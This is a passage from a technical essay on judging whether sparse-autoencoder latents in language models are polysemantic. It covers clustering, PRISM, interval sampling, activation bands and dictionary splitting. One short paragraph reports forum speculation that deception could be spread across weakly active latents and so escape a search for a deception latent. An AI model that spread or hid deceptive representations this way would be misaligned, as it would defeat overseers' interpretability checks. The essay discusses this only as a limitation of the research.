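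The weighted embedding also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the three-coordinate example, suppose we turn the axes of the first two coordinates by 45 degrees. The latent's weights become (1.41, 0, 0), and the sentences become (1.41, 1.41, 3) and (1.41, −1.41, 3). Every length, angle and activation stays the same, but both weighted embeddings are now (2, 0, 0), so the sailing and surgical sentences look identical. The weighted embedding is therefore informative only if the individual coordinates mean something. They plausibly do in a layer of neurons, but there is less reason to expect this in the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer, which many autoencoders read.

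| Representation | What makes two examples similar | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | Their wording and subject | Splits a single meaning by topic |
| The model's activation | Everything the model represents at that point | Features that don't affect the latent dominate |
| Activation weighted by input weights | The coordinates that activated the latent | The result depends on the choice of axes |

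Foote's only results on latents come from a 512-latent autoencoder for a network with 64 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. For the typical latent, the largest distance between the weighted embeddings of any two activating images was 0.45. This is below the threshold of 0.5 used for GPT-2, so at least half of the latents would have formed a single group under the same rule. But the typical latent responded to only seven test images, so there were few examples to cluster.

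Foote then added a penalty to the training loss for latents whose weighted embeddings varied. The typical largest distance fell to 0.28. Training targeted these distances directly, so the drop isn't independent evidence that the latents became cleaner. With the penalty, almost four times as many latents were active on each image, and replacing the neurons with the reconstruction lowered accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 1.5.

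### How many groups?

A distance threshold lets the data determine the number of groups, but someone has to choose the threshold, which has no natural value. O'Mahony and colleagues tuned it for the layer and used 15. At that value, the examples for neuron 1 of their network split into general underwater scenes and scuba divers, but the two groups merged above about 17. The apples and sports scenes of neuron 35 stayed separate up to about 28. Groups that stay separate over a wide range of thresholds are therefore more likely to reflect unrelated meanings.

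K-means requires the number of groups, *k*, in advance. The methods for image networks in *PURE* (2024) and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) always use two groups. *PURE* includes a neuron that seems to have three meanings. When the 100 images that activate it most strongly were split into two groups, the groups were hardly more coherent than the full set, so a score based on that improvement would not identify the neuron as mixed.

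K-means also tends to overlook rare meanings. It looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between each example and the centre of its group. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 examples have a second meaning and lie at a distance *D* from the centre of the other 980. Giving them a group of their own lowers the total by

$$\frac{20 \times 980}{1000}\,D^2 = 19.6\,D^2$$

K-means could instead split the whole sample in half along a direction unrelated to the second meaning, such as formal versus informal writing. If the examples are normally distributed along that direction with standard deviation *s*, this split lowers the total by about 637*s*². With two groups, k-means therefore isolates the rare meaning only if *D* is more than about 5.7*s*. If the two meanings were equally common, *D* would need to be only about 1.6*s*. Asking for more groups helps, but k-means may use the extra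 groups to divide the common meaning further.

Another option is to try several values of *k* and keep the best. Gupta and Kumar (2025) do this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, a study of neurons in the image network ResNet-50. They took the 50 image patches that activated each neuron most, embedded them with CLIP (a network trained on images and their captions), and ran k-means with *k* from 2 to 5. They chose between these by the silhouette, which compares an example's average distance *a* to its own group with its average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

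$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette is undefined for a single group, so this search can't identify a latent's examples as one group. Gupta and Kumar set the score to zero if no split gives a positive silhouette, but splitting a single group in half usually gives a positive value.

They therefore compared each score with a baseline meant to represent chance. For the silhouette, they made the baseline by rotating all the embeddings together. Rotation preserves the distances between points, so it should change the silhouette only through small differences in where k-means starts. Gupta and Kumar nevertheless report that the silhouette perfectly separates real neurons in the last block of layers from the baseline. It is hard to see how the baseline they describe could produce that result. Two other parts of the index, which compare the groups with image categories and with text descriptions,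 don't have this flaw. The rankings were also unstable. Using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the image patch that activated each neuron most. The activation rose when the new patch came from the same group as the original and fell when it came from the neuron's other group, which is odd if the neuron responds strongly to both. Perhaps a patch has to fit the surrounding image to activate the neuron strongly.

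A useful baseline for a latent would be a set of examples that share one concept but vary in everything else, such as 1,000 sentences that mention string. If the latent's groups are no further apart than the groups k-means finds in those sentences, the clustering is not evidence that the latent is mixed. Random text is a poor substitute because its subjects vary more than those of almost any latent's examples.

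*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters pieces of an explanation instead of texts, with an algorithm that doesn't need *k* set in advance. A language model reads a neuron's strongest examples and drafts an explanation that includes every plausible cue. The method then splits the draft into single conditions and clusters them. The average neuron had about five meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, but between two and two and a half in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The neurons themselves may differ, or the explainer may draft its list differently for each model. The count can't include a meaning missing from the first draft.

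### PRISM

Kopf and colleagues built PRISM to give each unit several labels instead of one. They ran it on about 60 randomly chosen units per model, using neurons from GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and latents from GPT-2 small and Gemma Scope.

PRISM cuts C4, a large collection of web text, into excerpts of 512 tokens. For each unit, it averages the activation over each excerpt and samples 1,000 excerpts, evenly spaced by rank, from the top 1%. This gives more variety than taking the 1,000 strongest. A separate network then embeds the sampled excerpts, and k-means sorts them into five groups. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a short label for each group based on the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, in which the most active tokens are bracketed.

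PRISM then computes two scores. For the polysemanticity score, it embeds the five labels and averages the cosine similarity between each pair. It treats a high average as evidence of one meaning and a low average as evidence of several. Kopf and colleagues justify fixing *k* at five on the grounds that if a unit has one meaning, the surplus groups should get similar labels.

The other score measures whether the labels are right. Gemini writes ten new texts to fit a label, and the score compares the unit's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. It is an AUC, the share of pairs in which the text written to fit the label activates the unit more than the random text. A perfect label would score 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

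| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| *Checks on GPT-2 XL neurons:* | | | |
| Labels taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | – |
| Labels written for random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 | – |

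The last two rows are sanity checks. In one, Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five labels that belonged to other neurons. In the other, they replaced the neuron's examples with random sentences, shuffled the sentences and their highlighted tokens into groups, and had Gemini label the groups as usual. Both changes lowered the AUC, as they should.

In the same checks, the best of five wrong labels scored 0.65 to 0.68, because taking the highest of several noisy scores pushes the result above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The baseline for the 0.85 on GPT-2 XL neurons is therefore about 0.65. On average, PRISM's labels did no better than the single label from the earlier method.

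A high score for the best label also doesn't show that a neuron has several meanings, since one good label and four useless ones would produce it. As a rough check, a best score of 0.85 and an average of 0.65 for GPT-2 XL imply that the other four labels averaged 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.49 for labels taken from other neurons. The neuron's other four labels therefore seem to predict something, although they may be several descriptions of the same meaning.

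Kopf and colleagues' main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's labels for it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. These have little in common, and a single label would hide that. But all three are common in web text, so the groups might reflect the corpus more than the neuron. Showing that the neuron is mixed would require at least two of the labels to each predict its activation on new text better than a label borrowed from another neuron does.

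In the human check, one co-author labelled each of the five groups for six units and rated how coherent each set was on an 11-point scale. The co-author did not see PRISM's labels or know which units were being shown. For one unit, both the co-author and Gemini described nearly every group as units of time. For another, both found a mixture that included special occasions and US presidents, but they disagreed on other groups, where the co-author wrote "separation" and "encryption" and Gemini wrote about recollection and personal experiences. Kopf and colleagues report a high correlation between the co-author's ratings and PRISM's scores. This is weak evidence because it comes from six cases and one rater who helped to develop the method. The co-author also saw groups that k-means had already made, so the check tests the labelling and scoring but not the grouping.

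### When the labels don't predict the activations

Of the four sets of units, the Gemma Scope latents had the highest label similarity in every layer tested, so by PRISM's score they were the most monosemantic. They also had the worst labels, with an AUC of 0.54 for the best of five and 0.43 on average.

A high similarity score shows that Gemini wrote five similar labels, which is evidence of one meaning if the labels predict the latent's activations. Otherwise, the labels may be similar because they are all equally vague. PRISM's labels for GPT-2 small latents include "Product features or qualities" and "Locations offering services or events", which fit a large share of web pages. Five similar labels this broad would make a latent look monosemantic whatever it responds to. Zhang and Wang accept a label as evidence only if it predicts held-out activations better than an uninformative baseline.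 Applying that test here would mean comparing only the labels that pass, and for many latents there might be too few to compare.

Low scores don't prove that latents are uninterpretable, because the test is poorly suited to them. Kopf and colleagues' AUC counts a tie as a failure, so a latent that stays at zero on both the written text and the random text scores 0 for that pair instead of 0.5. This could explain an average below chance. Neurons rarely have exactly the same value on two texts, so they would not have this problem.

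The sampling may also fail for rare latents. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 appears in only about one excerpt in 200. About half of the top 1% of excerpts would then contain no activation, and the text embedding would group them all by subject. Averaging over 512 tokens also dilutes the activation of a latent that responds to a single word. The earlier method in the table got similar scores on the same latents (0.57 and 0.58), which suggests that the test at least partly explains the scores. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than latents, but these results could also mean that the test works better on neurons.

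As a baseline for the polysemanticity score, Kopf and colleagues drew five random labels for each unit and computed their similarity. A unit's real labels were usually clearly more similar to each other than the random ones were. For Llama neurons, though, the similarity of the real labels was often close to that of random labels. This could mean that the neurons are highly mixed, or that the labels have little to do with the neurons.

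### Groups that belong together

Even if every group is real and every label accurate, the latent may be faceted rather than mixed. Foote's main example, a neuron in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, separated into six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. Agglomerative clustering helps because it produces a tree that shows which groups would merge next. The two groups about events were neighbours in the tree, and a reader looking for a shared meaning can start from such neighbours.

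PRISM judges whether a latent is mixed by how similar its cluster labels are, which is a poor guide. If latent 812 responds to fastening with cord, its groups might get the labels "mooring a boat", "closing a wound" and "wrapping a parcel". A text embedding would place these far apart, so the latent would score as mixed. Kopf and colleagues noticed that Gemini tended to mention the context of the bracketed words, while the human labeller usually didn't. This would make the labels for a single concept even less similar.

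Changing the embedding network can also change the answer. Gupta and Kumar used two versions of CLIP's text encoder to score how distinctly each group of images matched a text description. Across 200 neurons, the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.21.

Some cases are hard for people to judge too. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent that responds to "cookies" both in recipes and in text about web browsers. A text embedding would probably separate the two kinds of example easily. But as with the two senses of "space", whether the latent counts as mixed depends on the list of concepts, and the groups are the same whichever list is used.

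Sometimes the examples share a property other than their subject. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that often activates on words such as "and" and "the" in passages about anatomy, where it helps the model produce the names of body parts. The paper groups examples by the internal components that led to each activation, which can put texts that look different in the same group.

Any shared description of the groups, such as "a cord pulled tight", needs the same check as "underwater" did. It should also predict activations in settings that none of the groups contained. If it predicts well only on boats, wounds and parcels, it just rewords the list of groups.

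### What the corpus leaves out

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) shows how much conclusions drawn from activating examples can depend on the corpus. One of its examples is neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated this neuron asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were historical statements that opened with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have found a clear theme and probably not looked for others.

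The researchers then examined 25 random neurons, using the ten strongest sentences from each of four corpora. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest sentences, compared with 14% of random sets of ten sentences. The rate was 82% for random directions in BERT's activation space, which don't correspond to any neuron. A shared theme in the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that theme.

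Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to geometry. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other. Along any direction, the most extreme sentences of a corpus are therefore likely to be neighbours and have something in common. The annotators also contributed, since one found 56 patterns per 100 directions and another found 160.

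As a result, clustering can miss mixed meanings or falsely suggest them. Examples from one corpus may form a single group and hide the neuron's other meanings, while examples from all four may form four groups that mostly reflect differences between the corpora. Several groups in a mixed corpus are therefore stronger evidence of mixed meanings if each group contains examples from more than one source.

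The effect should be different for latents, though Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't test any. A neuron has ten strongest sentences in any corpus, even an irrelevant one. But a latent is zero on most text, so a corpus that lacks its concept may give no examples at all. This protects against some false themes, but makes it easier to miss a real meaning. If a latent responds to both knitting patterns and computer code, its examples from a corpus without code will show only knitting, and no choice of embedding or *k* can reveal that it also responds to code.

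### How many examples are enough?

Even if the corpus contains every meaning, the sample may not. If a meaning accounts for a share *p* of the latent's activations, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* random activating examples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A sample of 20 activating examples has an 88% chance of including a meaning that accounts for 10% of the activations, but only a 33% chance of including one that accounts for 2%. A 95% chance of including the rarer meaning requires 149 examples.

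A single example is rarely enough to form a group. If she requires five, as O'Mahony and colleagues did, the sample has to be much larger:

| Share of activations | Random examples | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 88% | 4% |
| 10% | 100 | over 99% | 98% |
| 2% | 20 | 33% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 100 | 87% | 5% |
| 2% | 500 | over 99% | 97% |

Foote found a neuron in GPT-2 small whose main behaviour had almost 50 times as many examples as a rarer one. He kept at most 100 examples per neuron, so probably only about two showed the rarer behaviour. A minimum group size of five would have removed them. Without a minimum, the method keeps them, but two examples aren't enough to tell a real second meaning from noise. Looking for more examples like those two, or writing some, would be a better test than clustering the same sample again.

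The calculation assumes that the investigator draws activating examples independently and at random. Twenty examples from the same few documents provide less evidence than twenty from different ones. More seriously, the strongest examples are not a random sample of all activations. If the second meaning activates the latent only weakly, Foote's cutoff at 75% of the maximum excludes it. PRISM's top 1% of excerpts may also exclude it if the latent is active often. Taking more examples from the same range doesn't help, because the second meaning's activations lie outside it.

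## Do weak activations show a different meaning from strong ones?

Sometimes they do. A latent can respond strongly to one concept and weakly to another, and someone who reads only its strongest examples will conclude that it is monosemantic. But weak activations often fit a latent's label poorly for other reasons, so off-topic weak examples don't prove a second meaning.

### Why the strongest examples can look clean

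Suppose latent 812 responds to both sailing and surgery, but its encoder direction lies much closer to sailing. The two concept directions are perpendicular, and the latent's weights are 0.95 for sailing and 0.31 for surgery, with an offset of −2. If the strength of each concept ranges from 0 to 10, the clearest sailing sentence activates the latent at 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 and the clearest surgical sentence at 3.1 − 2 = 1.1. No surgical sentence can appear among the strongest examples, even if the corpus contains more surgery than sailing.

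The strongest activations can nearly all have one meaning even when both meanings are equally common. Suppose sailing and surgery each account for half of a latent's activations, and each half is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, with an average of 10 for sailing and 8 for surgery. In a sample of 29,000 activations, about 20 are above 16, and on average fewer than one of those is surgical. This happens because a small difference between the averages makes a large difference in how many activations fall far out in the tail.

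Bricken and colleagues had seen this in neurons, many of which seemed to have one meaning in their strongest examples but had several at weaker activations. They thought their earlier evaluations had relied too much on the strongest examples, so they designed one that covers the whole range of activations.

### The interval protocol

Bricken and colleagues divided the activation range of each unit (a latent or neuron), from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. Co-author Adam Jermyn then worked blind through a random selection of units. For each one, he formed a hypothesis about what it responds to and scored each interval separately against that hypothesis. The score combined his confidence in the hypothesis, how well the examples fitted it, how specific it was, and whether it fitted the tokens that the unit makes the model more likely to predict.

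Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median for latent intervals was 12, which corresponds to a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis.

The latents' stronger activation intervals fitted the hypothesis better than their weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may point in a slightly different direction from the feature they should represent, which would show up mainly as inconsistent behaviour at low activations.

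The scores are better evidence about latents in general than about any single latent. The evaluation scored 412 intervals from 162 units, an average of about 2.5 of the 11 intervals per unit, so it missed most of a typical unit's range. It also left out 292 of the 4,096 latents because they activated extremely rarely, and another 168 because they never activated on 100 million examples. All the latents came from a single-layer language model.

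A low score also doesn't distinguish a second meaning from noise, so an investigator still has to read the examples that lowered it.

### Equal widths or equal counts?

Intervals of equal width can contain very different numbers of activations. Suppose a latent's activations become exponentially rarer with strength, with an average of 1 and a maximum of 11. Each of the 11 intervals is then one unit wide. An investigator who reads five examples from each gets this sample:

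| Activation | Share of all activations | Share of total activation strength | Examples read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 63% | 26% | 5 |
| 1–2 | 23% | 33% | 5 |
| 2–3 | 9% | 21% | 5 |
| 3–4 | 3% | 11% | 5 |
| 4–5 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 5–11 (six intervals) | 0.7% | 4% | 30 |

More than half of the 55 examples come from the strongest 0.7% of the activations. The weakest interval contains most of the activations but supplies only five examples. If a second meaning accounts for a tenth of the activations in that interval, there is only a 41% chance that at least one of the five examples shows it.

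The alternative is to use quantiles, such as deciles, which each contain a tenth of the activations. In this example, nine of the ten deciles lie below 2.3, about a fifth of the maximum, so the investigator mostly reads typical weak activations. But the top decile covers everything from 2.3 to 11, so it could hide a change of meaning between moderate and very strong activations.

Equal-width intervals are therefore better for finding out whether the meaning changes with activation strength, and quantiles for finding out what the latent usually responds to. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) again used evenly spaced intervals, for autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that the latents were named based on their strongest examples and that the displays did not use deciles. It proposed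 printing each interval's share of the activations beside its examples. This easy addition would show readers both how the meaning changes and how common each part of the range is.

### Latents whose concept a program can check

Judging examples by hand limits the sample size, but for a few concepts Bricken and colleagues could write a program to judge them. The program for Arabic compares how likely a piece of text is to appear in Arabic-script text with how likely it is to appear in the training data as a whole.

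Of the tokens that activate the Arabic-script latent, 81% are Arabic. The share rises from 25% at the faintest activations to 98% above 5, so someone who read only the strongest examples would overestimate how specific the latent is. But even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training data, so the faint activations aren't random.

The overall average of 81% Arabic also limits how common barely active tokens can be. If at most 98% of the remaining tokens are Arabic, barely active tokens can make up no more than about 23% of the total, because a larger share would pull the average below 81%.

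Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero and measured how the model's predictions changed. The latent had helped the model predict Arabic in its strongest examples and, to a lesser extent, in examples about half as strong. They did not test the faintest activations this way. They also trained a second language model from a different random starting point, with its own autoencoder. The second autoencoder's Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91 with the original across about 40 million tokens, but was more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1. So at least some of the off-topic activations seem to come from the particular training run rather than from the concept of Arabic script.

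Their DNA latent shows that the test itself can be wrong. The program looked for strings of the letters A, C, G and T spanning at least two tokens, because a single token such as "CAT" could also be a word. Above an activation of 6, all ten random examples were DNA sequences. At weaker activations, the program often rejected the text, so the latent looked much less specific.

Bricken and colleagues then read random examples from several activation levels. In all but two of the cases where the program and the latent disagreed, the latent was right. The program had rejected DNA written with spaces, as in "TGG AGT", and the characters that introduce a sequence in the notation 5'-TCT, where the latent helps the model predict the letters that follow. Most of the apparent loss of meaning at low activations therefore came from errors in the program.

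The same fault can affect strong activations. A Hebrew-script latent sometimes activates strongly on spaces and punctuation, which the program doesn't count as Hebrew because other scripts share them. An investigator should therefore read the apparent errors before treating them as evidence of a second meaning.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

A program can't easily check whether a text is about a particular bridge. For this, Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. One of their latents, from a dictionary of 34 million, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. They gave Claude 3 Opus the latent's description and about 1,000 of its activations, and asked for a score from 0 to 3:

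| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole context |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The judge rated the examples with strong activations as highly consistent with the description, and scores fell as the activations weakened. The strongest examples were essentially all references to the bridge, while the weaker ones also included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

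A graded rubric is more informative here than a yes-or-no program. The rubric would give an example about another San Francisco landmark a 1 or 2 and an example about tax law a 0, while a program like the Arabic one would count both as errors. But the rubric can't distinguish a second meaning from noise, since both would score 0.

The weak examples of some latents are harder to classify. For example, one latent responds to transit infrastructure such as trains, tunnels and bridges, but also activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The latent may respond to anything that provides a way through, or the examples may be only loosely related and the shared concept one that a reader imposes on them. Testing the latent on text about doorways and pipes would help to decide between these explanations.

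Templeton and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to describe, and say the latents do not represent the whole dictionary. They also scored randomly chosen latents with the same rubric and found them significantly more specific than neurons from the previous layer, but this doesn't show that a typical latent is as specific as the one for the bridge.

### Why would weak activations be off topic?

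Suppose the texts that activate latent 812 strongly are all about sailing, and many of those that activate it weakly are about surgery. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for this kind of pattern, and each predicts something different about new text.

The strength of an activation may reflect how clearly the model has identified the concept. For example, a sailing latent might activate weakly on "She pulled the line tight" because the sentence could describe a sailor or a surgeon. An investigator can test this by adding a sentence before it that makes the context clear. A sentence added afterwards would not help, because the model processes text from left to right. The activation should become strong after a sentence about a harbour and disappear after one about an operating theatre.

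The latent may activate most strongly on central cases and more weakly on related ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does on other landmarks. If so, activation should fall steadily as the subject moves away from sailing. To test this, people who have not seen the activations can rank subjects such as yacht racing, canoeing, swimming and surgery by how close they are to sailing. If surgery activates the latent more strongly than canoeing does, relatedness is a poor explanation for the weak activations.

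Weak activations can come from interference, because superposition gives unrelated concepts slightly overlapping directions. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a concept with a strength of 10 would add only about 0.2 to the latent's input. Several concepts would usually have to coincide to push the input above zero. To test for interference, the investigator can rewrite a weak example about surgery, keeping the surgery and changing everything else. The activation should usually disappear if interference caused it. If interference is the cause, a large random sample of weak examples should also cover many subjects, with none much more common than in the corpus.

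**The latent's direction may be slightly wrong.** Training can tilt a latent away from the concept it mainly represents, for instance when the dictionary is too small. The investigator can train a linear probe to separate sailing text from other text, then run it on the weak surgical examples. If the probe still detects sailing text but scores the surgical examples no higher than other unrelated text, the surgical activations came from the latent's direction and not from the way the model represents sailing. A latent from an autoencoder trained with a different random seed provides an easier but less direct comparison.

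Surgery itself may be a second meaning of the latent. If so, newly written surgical sentences with no boats, ropes or tight lines should activate it more often than matched sentences about dentistry or cookery. Making the surgical text clearer should not raise the activation above a low ceiling, which was 1.1 in the earlier example. If the weak activations instead reflected graded confidence, removing the ambiguity would produce either a strong activation or none.

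These explanations can overlap. A latent with a weight of 0.31 on surgery has both a slightly wrong direction and a weak second meaning. Whether to call it mixed depends partly on how much of its activity comes from surgery. The label may also be wrong, as the DNA program was. If so, a better description should cover the weak examples and predict new ones.

Clustering can help if the investigator samples the weak range separately. For example, among 200 random examples with activations between 0 and 2, the examples about surgery might form their own cluster.

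### Counting activations or weighting them

An investigator who has labelled examples from the whole activation range still has to combine the labels. Suppose latent 812 has 900 weak activations with an average strength of 1, and 100 strong ones with an average strength of 10. Of the weak activations, 30% are on topic, compared with 98% of the strong ones.

| | Activations | On-topic activations | Total strength | On-topic strength |
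|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 900 | 270 | 900 | 270 |
| Strong | 100 | 98 | 1,000 | 980 |
| All | 1,000 | 368 (37%) | 1,900 | 1,250 (66%) |

The last column assumes that on-topic and off-topic activations are equally strong within each group. Only 37% of the latent's activations are on topic, but they make up 66% of its activation mass (total activation strength).

Bricken and colleagues use this kind of weighting for the Arabic latent, in a plot they take from earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues. The idea is that errors at low strength should count for less, because an activation of 10 adds ten times as much of the decoder direction to the reconstruction as an activation of 1. Most of the latent's total strength comes from Arabic text.

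One could also weight activations by the square of their strength, since the training loss measures squared error. With this weighting, the latent would be 92% on topic if every weak activation were exactly 1 and every strong one exactly 10. The same activations can give 37%, 66% or 92%, so a reported percentage is hard to interpret unless the weighting is also reported.

The count matters for an alarm that sounds whenever the latent is active, because 63% of the alarms would be false. Ignoring the weak activations would make 98% of the alarms correct, but the alarm would miss 270 of the 368 on-topic cases. The weighted figure is more useful for measuring how much of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction fits its label.

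None of the percentages shows whether the latent is mixed, because the 630 off-topic weak activations might all be about surgery or might have nothing in common.

### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about low scores at very weak activations, which they expect to mean little. They observe that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make latents more specific without increasing the reconstruction error much. They also argue that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

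Bricken and colleagues explain why this should be true. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the scores for the next token is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. In larger models, later layers can respond to the activation in more complicated ways, and they say their argument for these models rests on conjectures and heuristics. Even if each weak activation has a small effect, there may be many of them, and in the example above they supply nearly half of the total strength.

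Forum discussion of the Claude 3 Sonnet results raised a different objection, based on circuits, the chains of computation that link features in one layer to features in another. Suppose a later latent adds the outputs of the Golden Gate Bridge latent and a latent for positive sentiment. When the bridge latent is strongly active, an investigator can interpret the result as roughly "a positive remark about the bridge". When both inputs are weak, the later latent may still activate, but the investigator doesn't know what the weak bridge activation represents, so the explanation covers only part of what the circuit does.

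The same discussion included a possibility that matters more for safety. Several latents might each represent a little of a concept such as deception when weakly active, and together affect the model's behaviour. Their labels would describe only what activates them strongly, so a search for a deception latent would miss them.

One result from Templeton and colleagues seems to count against this in a related case. When they fixed a latent that responds to code errors at minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output of a faulty program as if the fault were not there. This suggests that the latent carries much of the information about the error. But this intervention goes far beyond removing the latent, and it could also override contributions from the weak ranges of other latents. Setting the latent to zero would have been a better test.

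The bridge experiment has a similar limit. Fixing the bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This supports the label for strong activations but is not evidence about what weak ones do.

Rounding weak activations to zero also leaves the second concept in the model. If latent 812's surgical activations fall below the threshold, the latent will look monosemantic, but the model's activation vector will still represent surgery. Unless another latent captures that information, it becomes part of the reconstruction error. The rounding result shows that the average error grows little, but a rare concept could be lost without changing the average much.

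Bricken and colleagues suspect that latents may have some mixed meaning at low activations. Weak activations matter less when an investigator wants clear examples of a concept than when they want to explain a circuit or rule out an unexpected use.

### Different concepts at different strengths

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about neurons in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They propose that each concept occupies its own band of a neuron's activation, so investigators should interpret bands instead of whole neurons. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of a layer's output vector, whose value can be negative or positive.

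Their concepts are the categories of standard text collections, such as four news topics, six emotions and 14 types of encyclopedia article. Each neuron's activations on a category's texts were roughly normally distributed, often with different averages for different categories. For neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, science and technology news texts with activations near the category's average were about microprocessors. Those near the upper edge of the range also involved business, such as subscription plans, while those near the lower edge also involved sport or world news. Google's Gemini Pro identified these themes, but not blind, because it was given the categories and the part of the range each text came from.

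Haider and colleagues tested whether the bands affect the model's behavior by trying to erase one category at a time. For Llama, they selected the 30% of neurons with the highest average absolute activation for that category. They then set each of these neurons to zero either on every text or only when its value lay within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that category. Both methods should make the model fail on the target category, but erasing only the band should harm its performance on other texts less.

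| Category set, Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy lost on target (whole neuron / band) | Accuracy lost on other categories (whole neuron / band) | Perplexity (whole neuron / band) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93 / 94 points | 66 / 48 points | 12.8 / 8.0 |
| Emotions | 80 / 80 points | 70 / 59 points | 11.6 / 8.1 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 99 / 99 points | 91 / 66 points | 12.2 / 7.9 |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and the unmodified model scored 7.0. Erasing the band was as effective against the target and did less damage elsewhere. In GPT-2, damage to the other encyclopedia categories fell from 15 points to 1.5. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other categories.

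These results show that a neuron's activation strength contains information about the category, but not that the bands are separate. Erasing only the band in Llama still lowered scores on the other categories by 48 to 66 points. Haider and colleagues also measured how much the activations for pairs of categories overlap. For Llama and news topics, only 18% of the comparisons had less than 25% overlap, while 28% had more than 75%. For emotions, the figures were 4% and 42%. The encyclopedia categories overlapped much less in BERT, where 86% of comparisons had less than 25% overlap. Haider and colleagues accept that their method can't fully disentangle the concepts in a neuron.

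Different bands can also reflect a single concept. If a neuron's value rose with the formality of the text, sports reports, world news and business news would each have a different average. Erasing the business band would then damage business predictions more than the others, as in these experiments. Haider and colleagues also define polysemantic neurons loosely. They count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks among the most active for more than one category, so a neuron with a large value on every text would qualify.

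They also ran a preliminary experiment on latents, using two Gemma Scope autoencoders and the encyclopedia categories. They considered only latents that were active on at least 10% of a category's training texts, and erased the most active fifth of these. That was 81 latents per category in a dictionary of about 16,000 and 59 in one of about 65,000. Erasing whole latents reduced accuracy on the other categories by 17 points in the smaller dictionary and 18 in the larger one. Erasing only the bands had a comparable effect on the target category, but reduced accuracy on the others by 14 and 10 points. Perplexity rose by 9.5 and 6.2 when whole latents were erased, and by 1.0 and 0.3 when only the bands were.

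Haider and colleagues conclude that latents are not strictly monosemantic and that some mix related concepts. If the concepts are related, though, the latents may be broad or faceted rather than mixed. The experiment also selected frequently active latents, which are more likely to be general, and erased dozens of them together. A latent for proper names, for example, could be strongly active in articles about companies and weakly active in articles about plants. Erasing one activation band would then do less damage than erasing the whole latent, even though the latent has only one meaning.

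The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single latent means one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active. To show that, an investigator would have to label one latent's weak and strong examples separately, without knowing which set is which, and then check on new text that each label predicts activations in its own range better than the other does.

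## If a larger dictionary divides the latent, was it mixed?

A latent that a larger dictionary divides was not necessarily mixed. If latent 812 responds to both sailing and surgery, a larger dictionary may replace it with one latent for each. But larger dictionaries also divide latents with a single meaning, because extra latents let the autoencoder describe finer variations of the same concept. To find out which has happened, an investigator has to examine the latents that replaced the original, called its successors below.

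### Matching latents across dictionaries

Latent 812 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 812 in another, even if both dictionaries were trained on the same activation vectors. So the investigator has to match latents by what they do.

Bricken and colleagues match them by their activations. They run the same text through both autoencoders and compare two latents, A and B, whose activations on token *t* are *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ. Over a set of tokens *T*, the similarity is

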